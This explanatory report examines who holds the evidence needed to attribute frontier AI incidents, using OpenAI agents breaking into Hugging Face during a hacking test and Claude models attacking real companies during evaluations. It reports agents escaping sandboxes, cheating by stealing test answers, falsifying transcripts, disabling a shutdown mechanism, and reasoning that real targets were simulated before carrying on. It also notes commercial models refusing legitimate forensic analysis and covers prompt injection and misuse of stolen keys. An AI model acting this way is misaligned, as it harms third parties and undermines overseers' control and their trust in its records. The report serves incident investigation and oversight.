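# Who holds the forensic evidence needed to attribute a frontier AI incident

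## What it takes to attribute an AI incident

Attributing an AI incident means establishing which system caused it, who was operating that system, and why the system acted as it did. Police, security firms and intelligence agencies have long attributed computer break-ins, and much of their method applies to AI incidents, but different parties hold the evidence. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) often has the only full record of what its models did, while victims, hosting companies, intelligence agencies and government testers each have only part of the evidence.

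Definitions of an AI incident vary. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the broad definition used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation: an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A frontier AI incident is one that involves a frontier developer's model. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, in which OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, clearly qualifies. But it would probably fall outside the reporting rules of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, because according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, those rules exclude events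 that occur during structured testing.

### The records

Most of the incidents at issue involve an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, such as by running commands, browsing or logging in to accounts. An agent is built around a model, which consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever holds the weights can run the model again. Scaffolding is the ordinary code that passes instructions and results between the model and its tools. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the model from other systems.

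A single run of an agent produces a transcript, the full record of its instructions, reasoning, actions and results. The model writes out its reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it acts, and usually only the developer can see all of it. Computers also automatically record telemetry, which is data about a system's operation, such as accounts, timings, network traffic and safety alerts. Victims have telemetry too, from their own side of the connection. Anyone who wants others to rely on these records also needs a chain of custody, a documented history of who held each piece of evidence and whether anyone altered it.

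### Five questions

Attribution breaks down into five questions, and an investigator can answer some of them while knowing almost nothing about the others:

1. Which machine or account acted?
2. Which model acted, and in which version?
3. Who was running it?
4. What caused the behaviour: an instruction, misuse, a faulty set-up, or the model's own choice?
5. Who is responsible?

Tracing an attack to a machine is familiar work. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), the standard older account, notes that an attacker may hijack, rent or own a computer, and that each case gives investigators different leads. A rented server may come with registration details and logs at the rental company, and the attacker's own equipment may reveal a location. When agents are involved, this trail can end early. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions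 spread across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, with the controlling instructions staged on public services. An address in the victim's log may then lead to a machine that no longer exists, so the investigator needs the host's records to go further.

Investigators need to know the exact version of the model involved, not just the product name. The version has to cover the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation) and the scaffolding as well as the weights. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who knew only which weights were running would have missed the cause. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to include the exact version, because nobody can reconstruct the incident without it.

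Several parties may share the role of running a model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the developer who built the system, the deployer who operates it and serves it to others, the user who gives it instructions, and the compute provider who supplies the hardware. Microsoft, for example, deploys OpenAI's models in its own products. The deployer can generally see all of an agent's outputs, whereas a flight-booking site the agent visits can see only its own transactions. An agent can also start other agents, and Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when one had done so. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI both developed and operated the model, so identifying the model largely established who was running it. If a criminal had run it through a rented account, identifying the operator would have taken much more work.

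Assigning responsibility is a judgement that depends on the other four answers and on law or custom. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) states that the intrusion would have been a felony if a human had done it. The comparison conveys how serious the acts were, but it doesn't settle who should be held responsible when the developer says nobody ordered the break-in.

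Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, in which uncertainty tends to grow as an inquiry moves from technical facts towards motive. They recommend that investigators state findings as probabilities. For an AI incident, this is best done separately for each question, since investigators can be nearly certain about an account and still know little about why the model acted.

### What is new compared with ordinary cyberattacks

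In the older account, investigators work on three levels: how the intrusion happened, what kind of operation and attacker were behind it, and who was responsible and why. Many of their best clues come from human habits. The Chinese military officers whom the United States indicted in 2014 had set their control servers to go quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, which matched business hours in Shanghai. In another case, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike traced the online handle "cpyy" to a named man, then used his photo albums to place him at a military building in Shanghai.

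An AI agent has no lunch breaks or personal photo albums to help investigators identify it, as a human attacker might. The people who launch it may still leave such traces, but the thousands of steps it then takes may contain none. This makes the operator somewhat harder to trace, although Rid and Buchanan already warned that working hours and language settings are easy to fake. Establishing which model acted and what caused its behaviour is a different kind of problem from attributing an attack carried out by humans.

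An AI model is harder to identify than ordinary malware because it normally leaves no copy of itself on the victim's machines. Ordinary attackers often load their software onto those machines, where investigators can recover it. Investigators can then compute a hash, a short signature that stays the same as long as the file does, and compare it with the hashes of known malicious programs. They can also look for code shared with other programs. Researchers linked the malware Duqu to the creators of Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, because the two shared key modules that were not widely available. When the attacker uses an AI model, the victim receives commands while the model's weights stay on a computer elsewhere, so there is no file to hash. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events and still could not say whether the attacker had used a commercial model with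 its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI named its own models five days after that disclosure. Even a firm identification may narrow the field very little, because a popular model, unlike the modules in Duqu, has many users.

Rid and Buchanan partly address the question of cause. They accept that a small power cut might be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something larger, or an accident during reconnaissance. In all three cases, a person had decided to break in. With an AI agent, the operator may have asked for something else entirely, and the investigator then has to explain why the software behaved as it did.

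*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", classes a harmful act as misalignment if the system knew that it was violating the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system didn't realise it was causing harm. The same act can have many possible motives. For example, if a model deletes the code that monitors it to make a program run faster, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough to prevent this, but a model that means to escape oversight will find a way round the filter. The essay lists ten alarming cases for which researchers found a more innocent explanation. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, and stopped doing so once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. The ten cases make a good argument against inferring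 intent from an act alone, but because they were chosen to make that point, they don't show how often the innocent explanation is right.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors (training, system prompt, scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors (failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly). One incident can have causes of all three kinds. User prompts help identify contextual factors, and logs of changes to the system help identify system factors. The model's reasoning, responses and actions, with their timestamps and identifiers, help identify all three. In 2025, outside researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. Outsiders could see that the filters had failed, but they would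 have needed the activity logs and the chain of thought to tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognised it as malicious and complied. Even the chain of thought does not always accurately show what produced an action.

Investigators also want to rerun the incident under altered conditions. According to the forensics essay, they need at least a saved message history and snapshots of the file system, and even these may not be enough if the agent interacted with live outside services. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, asks for more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. Developers have nearly all of this and victims almost none,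 but even a developer may not find the cause. Anthropic, after examining incidents involving its own models, reported that it "could not identify a single root cause".

People who agree on the facts can still weigh the causes differently. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, interviewee Mitchell stresses that humans built agents to find exploits and put them in flawed or permissive environments: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research organisation Apollo Research, stresses that the agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised. Both can be right, since a bad set-up and an unauthorised choice can contribute to the same incident, but the two explanations suggest different remedies and perhaps different culprits.

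### Four senses of holding the evidence

Saying that a company or agency "holds the evidence" can mean that it possesses the records, can read them, can prove they are genuine, or has the authority to publish a finding. In practice, the same organization does not always meet all four conditions.

Hugging Face had a log of the attacker's actions but at first could not analyze it quickly. Its staff submitted the log to commercial frontier models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The company then used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The developer's records can also be hard to interpret. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry into the intrusion, drew on about 1,300 transcripts. These were so numerous and long that the investigators delegated much of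 the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The investigators also mistook "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects until they learned that it was an agent's name.

Proving that a record is genuine is a separate task. METR found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A chain of custody that begins when the developer exports a file would not expose this, because the agents falsified the record while it was still being created. Outsiders may also worry that a developer has misread its own logs. OpenAI (2026) brought in advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of what the models had done.

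Public attribution also requires the authority to publish the evidence. METR read raw chains of thought and included more than 100 excerpts in its private report to OpenAI. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty and had the right to redact other non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. For governments, Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* treats when to name a culprit as a decision in its own right. American practice has varied widely. In 2012 the US defence secretary described an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later without linking the two, whereas the 2014 indictment named five Chinese officers and set out what they had allegedly stolen.

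### Which holder can answer which question

Rid and Buchanan use "aperture", a term from intelligence work, for the range of sources an investigator can draw on. Moonlight Maze was a series of intrusions into US government networks that came to light in 1998. American officials attributed it to Russia by combining the digital traces with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead imagery. Rid and Buchanan conclude from cases like this that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. That conclusion holds up better for the human operator of an AI system than for the model, because intercepted phone calls will not contain the model's reasoning.

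The table sets the five questions against four holders of evidence. "Hosts" are the companies whose servers and services the victim or the attacker used. An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Later sections justify each entry.

| Question | Developer | Victim and hosts | Intelligence agency | AI institute |
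|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which machine or account acted? | Yes, on its own systems | Yes, as far as their logs reach | Partly, where it already collects | No |
| Which model and version? | Yes, if it ran or served the model | Seldom | Partly, through intercepts or human sources | Partly, by comparison with models it has tested |
| Who was running it? | Yes, if it ran the model itself; otherwise partly, from account records | Partly, from rental and registration records | Often best placed, especially for operators abroad | No |
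| What caused the behaviour? | Best placed, but may not be able to settle it | No | Partly: the human operator's motives | Partly, if it can rerun the model |
| Who is responsible? | Supplies facts about its own conduct | Supply evidence of harm | Can inform a government's finding | Can give technical advice |

The developer has much less evidence when someone else runs the model from open or stolen weights, because it has no transcript and no account to look up. No holder has a "yes" in the table for responsibility. Courts, regulators and governments make that judgement, and they depend on the holders for their facts. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams on the Hugging Face intrusion, wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct.

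## How the Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI

Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence linking OpenAI's models to the intrusion, but neither made the connection until they compared their findings on 20 July 2026, a week after the intrusion ended. Most of the detail about how they did so comes from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. CrowdStrike checked its key findings, but the report is still OpenAI's account of its own failure. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated together, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to limit their inquiry to the events of 7 to 13 July, before the two companies made the link.

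### Warnings before the intrusion

In May, OpenAI was training several models in sandboxes, many of which were supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents could install software through Artifactory, JFrog's package store, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. Agents began leaving notes for one another there, and by 26 May they could also make Artifactory fetch material from the internet for them. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

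On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program checks many points on a network to see which respond. Responders traced the sweep to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff didn't treat this as an emergency and advised that the test could continue.

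Late on 4 July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response didn't know about the message board, although on-call staff had seen it eight days earlier. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) counts the June alert among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

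### What Hugging Face could tell from its logs

The agents regained internet access on 8 July. They reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers to their test, and between 11 and 13 July they used leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to break into its systems. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased model that OpenAI calls an internal-only research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public, did some of it.

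Hugging Face detected the break-in without help from OpenAI. It uses a language model to sort through its security telemetry, and a combination of signals flagged the compromise. By the time Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had reported it to law enforcement. From its log of more than 17,000 events, it had worked out the order of the attack, which credentials the attacker had touched, and which activity was a decoy. It could also tell that the attacker was an automated agent, apparently built on scaffolding made for security research. The guess about the scaffolding was a good one, since the agents were taking a security test, but it didn't identify the model or its operator. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* noted the following week that the company still had not publicly attributed the attack.

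Hugging Face published a much longer technical timeline in late July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary, which describes about 17,600 recovered actions. Many of these records came from a machine that Hugging Face didn't own. The agents had taken over a customer's application hosted on Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine, then matched the commands in them to records from their own servers. If the staff had been slower, or the agents had cleaned up more thoroughly, Hugging Face would presumably have seen the effects of many commands but not the commands themselves.

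By then Hugging Face could also suggest a motive. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names and files pointed to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the answers. The file names were a clue to who was operating the agents, because hardly anyone would want the answers except someone taking or running the tests. However, Hugging Face published this explanation after OpenAI had named its models, and OpenAI contributed to the document, so the companies' agreement about the motive is weaker evidence than if each had reached that conclusion separately.

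### Commercial models refused the forensic work

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the commercial models that refused to do much of Hugging Face's log analysis. Their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

Hugging Face says it instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. GLM-5.2 also helped it decipher most of the commands that the agents had encrypted and broken into pieces. Hugging Face doesn't give an error rate for this work, which matters because it relied on AI agents to separate real damage from decoys.

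Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the stolen credentials it contained, inside the company. This has another advantage for attribution, which Hugging Face doesn't mention. At that stage it didn't know whether the attacker was using a commercial model, so if it had uploaded its logs to one, it might have given its evidence to the company responsible.

Hugging Face advises potential victims to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to have it ready before an incident. It doesn't argue that companies should remove the filters. Its advice depends on such models remaining available, and Axios reported at the time that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Developers could also approve defenders in advance. OpenAI has a programme for this, Trusted Access for Cyber, but added Hugging Face to it only after the intrusion.

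### From customer enquiry to match

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, to ask whether the intrusion had affected any OpenAI data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity involving accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests at 17:37. The alert concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, a series of actions separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI says it saw no connection between the two at first. OpenAI's table of key events lists no alert for 11 to 13 July, when the agents were inside Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone on 19 July, the company might have taken much longer to find out what they had done elsewhere.

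While examining how the agents had attacked Artifactory, investigators found that one file involved was stored with an outside service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The file led them to a single account on that service, belonging to an ordinary user whose credentials had leaked. Since 9 July, the agents had been using it as a staging account, a place to store stolen data and attack tools. OpenAI preserved files from the account, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them.

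OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face again to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. So two of the credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected were also on Hugging Face's list of those an attacker had taken. Hugging Face added that its investigation had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same staging account at Organization 1. OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' role the next day.

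OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the hostname, or whether Hugging Face had recognised it as OpenAI's. Even if it had, the name would have been hard to interpret, because a hostname in an attacker's records may belong to the attacker, to another victim, or to a machine the attacker passed through.

The whole match has the same difficulty, because an outside attacker who had broken into both companies could have left all of these traces. OpenAI's enquiry of 17 July shows that it had not ruled out being a victim. The match showed that both companies were investigating the same incident, but OpenAI needed its internal records, which tied the activity to ExploitGym runs, to show that its own models had caused it.

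### What the hosting companies' records add

Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed on 28 July that the agents had hacked a customer's assets on Modal's platform, as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported. The agents had got in through the customer's application, which didn't require a login, and Modal says its platform remained secure. On the same day, OpenAI said its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services. They had used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read material in the other two.

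A hosting company can usually tell when someone used an account, what they stored there and which network address they connected from. These records are useful for showing how far an intrusion spread, but in this case they were much less useful for finding the operator, because the accounts were registered to other victims, whose credentials had leaked.

Network addresses had a similar problem. The agents sent requests through temporary tunnels and public web services, so a host's log might show only the last service in the chain. Hugging Face's compromised servers collected their instructions from a public dataset on the company's own platform. Their logs would therefore show a connection to Hugging Face but no direct connection to the agents.

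Hosts can sometimes identify the model, though. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a different attack, in which hackers installed Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a server they had compromised. Before cleaning the machine, the server's owner copied the hackers' working directory, which contained full session logs, including the hackers' prompts and the models' reasoning. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the models were running at OpenAI and used the machine on Modal only as a base. Hugging Face recovered the commands they sent to that machine but couldn't identify the model from them.

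### Where the published timelines differ

Press accounts give different dates for the start of the attack. Forlini dates it to 9 to 13 July, and Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) also places the hack on 9 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11 to 13 July, as does Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's co-founder, in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). The dates differ mostly because some include the preparation. The first action that Hugging Face recovered is from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, when the agents were still setting up their base on Modal. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the blogger Willison dates the start to "Thursday 8th" July, but the 8th was a Wednesday, so he probably meant the 9th.

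Sources also differ by a day on when OpenAI first got in touch. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the customer enquiry under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference three weeks before it published its report. The report's date of 17 July is more explicit.

The date on which OpenAI realised that its models were responsible matters more. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites two people who told Reuters that OpenAI realised this on 16 July, after Hugging Face's announcement. Forlini, also citing Reuters, writes that employees began to see signs that the agent had escaped over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. OpenAI's own date is 20 July. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's reporting contained inaccuracies but didn't specify them. The later date fits better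 with the customer enquiry of 17 July, which would have been strange to send if OpenAI already knew the answer. However, that argument relies on OpenAI's description of the enquiry, and the messages themselves would be better evidence.

OpenAI has also described the discovery in different ways. In its first statement, on 21 July, it said its security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) credits the company's own investigation with finding the link. The technical report and Willison's timeline both give Hugging Face a larger role. OpenAI's team found the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, but it needed Hugging Face's reply to confirm that the two incidents were the same.

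### How much the clues were worth

The following example is illustrative, and none of its numbers comes from the Hugging Face case. Suppose an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a given developer's models carried out an intrusion, which is a probability of 1%. The investigator then finds two clues. The first is 20 times as likely to appear if the developer's models were responsible as it is if they weren't, and the second is 50 times as likely. These two numbers are called likelihood ratios. If the clues are independent, the investigator can multiply the starting odds by both of them:

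1/99 × 20 × 50 = 1,000/99

Together, the two clues give odds of about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. The stronger clue alone would have raised the odds only to about 1 to 2.

The calculation goes wrong if the clues depend on each other. The ratio for the second clue should measure how much more likely that clue is under one explanation than the other *given that the first clue has appeared*. If the second clue mostly repeats the first, this ratio might be 2 instead of 50, and the final odds would be 40 to 99.

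| Evidence counted | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither clue | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| First clue only | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Both, if independent | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |
| Both, if the second adds only a factor of 2 | 40 to 99 | 29% |

The real clues overlapped. OpenAI found the Hugging Face credentials inside the staging account, which was already one of the links between the two companies. Whoever attacked Hugging Face might well have stored stolen credentials there, so once both companies had come across the account, finding the credentials in it was less surprising. The hostname was a more separate clue, because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran. But all three clues would be about as likely if an attacker had broken into both companies as they are under the true explanation, so multiplying their likelihood ratios does very little to distinguish the two.

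The agents collected some credentials that anyone could have found online and took others from inside Hugging Face. A match on the second kind is much stronger evidence, because few other people could have had them. OpenAI doesn't specify which kind the two replaced credentials were, although it says an attacker took them.

Neither company could have done this calculation alone on 19 July. Hugging Face knew which credentials it had replaced, but it couldn't see the files OpenAI had preserved. OpenAI was about to find credentials in those files and couldn't tell from them that Hugging Face had already replaced two. The starting odds also depended on private information, because OpenAI knew that it had been running hacking tests with reduced safeguards that month and that agents had already taken control of Artifactory once. If these facts justified starting odds of 1 to 9, the same two independent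 clues would give odds of about 111 to 1.

Unlike Hugging Face, OpenAI had transcripts that could have made the calculation unnecessary. In one, an agent wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". Searching the transcripts for Hugging Face's name on 16 July might have settled the question that day, but OpenAI had no particular reason to think it should look.

### Earlier activity that outsiders traced

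After OpenAI published its findings, outside researchers could compare other suspicious activity with what its agents were known to have done. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, names two experts who agreed with him after reviewing his findings. One of them, Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne, said the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee".

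Their agreement makes it less likely that Wiedermann-Moeller misread the evidence, but they judged the same material, so it doesn't add independent evidence. Similar behaviour is also weaker evidence than a matching credential, since another operator's agents could behave the same way. But OpenAI didn't dispute the attribution. It said its August report had covered the event of 13 May, and that it had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. The report mentions an agent using an exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file, but the researchers thought the probing went further. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that the probing was part of the July intrusion.

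In another case, the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found malicious activity affecting RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees did not realise their own AI was responsible until after the group had found the activity.

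## What developers' logs and telemetry can show

A developer that runs or serves a model keeps several kinds of records about it. Transcripts, where OpenAI could have found the Hugging Face intrusion, are one kind. The table lists the main kinds and the attribution questions each can help answer.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment data | Which account acted; who was running the model | The account may be stolen or fraudulent |
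| Prompts and outputs, with their metadata | Which model and version acted; what the operator asked for | Operators can lie to the model about their purpose |
| Chain of thought | What caused the behaviour | May be incomplete, or wrong about the model's reasons |
| Tool calls | Which machines the model acted on, and how | Show the act without the reason for it |
| Safety-classifier alerts | When the developer could have known, which bears on responsibility | Miss some attacks and flag some legitimate work |
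| Network logs | Which machine acted; where the operator connected from | Proxies can hide the origin |
| Training records | What caused the behaviour; what the developer chose to do | Rarely isolate a single cause |
| Weights | Which model acted, and what caused the behaviour, by rerunning it | A rerun only approximates the original situation |

When a customer was running the model, investigators would naturally start with account data, but it can lead them to the wrong person. Customers connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret code used to charge usage to their account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' ordinary traffic. In such a case, the account records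 correctly show whose key was used, but that person is a victim.

Data attached to individual requests can sometimes reveal who is behind false accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. According to TechInformed, Anthropic compared network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, sometimes with confirmation from other companies, and traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and the public can't inspect the metadata.

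Tool calls are the model's requests to run a command, open a page or send data. Comparing them with the prompts is often the quickest way to tell whether an operator ordered an attack or the model exceeded its instructions.

An alert is limited evidence that a model did harm. When Anthropic ran its safety classifiers, programs that score prompts and actions for danger, over transcripts of three break-ins by its own models, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), probably because the instructions openly described a hacking exercise. They would presumably have triggered just as early in an exercise that harmed nobody. An alert's timestamp can be more useful than its content. OpenAI's port-sweep alert of 27 June, for example, is now evidence of what the company could have known before the intrusion.

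### What investigators need beyond activity logs

An activity log records the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to have documentation of the system, access to the system, and details of the tools it used.

Investigators need training documentation as well as logs because a log can show what a model did without showing why it was prone to do it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI hypothesized that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, combined to cause this. An investigator could read every flattering conversation without learning about those changes. That would take a change log listing the new training data, feedback and learning methods, and even with that information, OpenAI could only offer a hypothesis.

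An agent's log covers only its own side of an interaction with a tool. If the agent works through a browser, the log may consist of page snapshots, which won't show what the user agreed to in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record how the agent gained access to each tool, the tool's state before and after use, and any errors. Users hold some of this information, such as the permissions they granted and the software on their machines, so even a cooperative developer's records may be incomplete.

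Investigators who want to rerun the incident also need the scaffolding and the settings, including the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the model's outputs vary. In the most serious cases, Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators access to the model's internal workings.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, the company found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

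All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied them. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open and neither company had noticed.

The victims had not detected the activity either, according to the two that Anthropic had reached by the time it published, although the earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had notified all three organisations on 27 July. Elsewhere in its post it says more broadly that the affected organisations had not detected the activity, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, reports that none of the three had noticed, but Anthropic was still trying to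 reach the third. Hugging Face had detected its intruder and needed help identifying it, whereas in this case the developer had to tell the victims that there was an incident to attribute.

The search also missed an incident because the AI agents it relied on to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set from runs with internet access. Anthropic's staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and no others as severe.

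The late discovery also makes a clean record less reassuring. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January break-in doesn't contradict that judgement, because it happened before release and without the usual safeguards, but it was still undiscovered two months later, when METR did its review.

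### What the models wrote about their targets

The transcripts established which models had acted and who was running them. They also contained long passages in which the models considered whether their targets were real, and Anthropic relied heavily on these passages in July to explain the cause.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but a real company had the same name. In four runs it found the real company, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually wrote that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

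Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real machines installed it, including a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from that scanner to enter the company's systems. Early on, the model wrote that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, because it didn't recognise the authorities that had certified the websites it was visiting and because the machines gave the year as 2026, which it assumed was made up.

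The third model, an unreleased research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. For most of the run, it described what it found as part of the exercise. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

From this, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its models had attacked real systems because they misidentified those systems as simulated. Anthropic also noted, cautiously, that the newest of the three models had behaved best.

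By September, Anthropic still considered the misconfiguration the immediate cause, but no longer a sufficient explanation. It described the models' reasoning as biased and their behaviour as reckless, and regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

### Chain of thought as evidence of motive

Anthropic changed its mind mostly because of experiments that only someone able to run the models could have done. In one, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions.

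I don't think this gap is all bias, and the experiment can't show how much of it is.

The copies had not read the prompt that said there was no internet access. Any reader told this would discount some signs that there was access.

A second experiment is more convincing. Researchers edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding evidence that the target was real, and reran the model from that point many times. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with the attack stayed at about 45%. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it attack less often.

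When researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So whether the targets were real did affect what the model did, but it carried on while it had any room for doubt. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave hints of unspoken doubt, but their output can include made-up content, and Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence.

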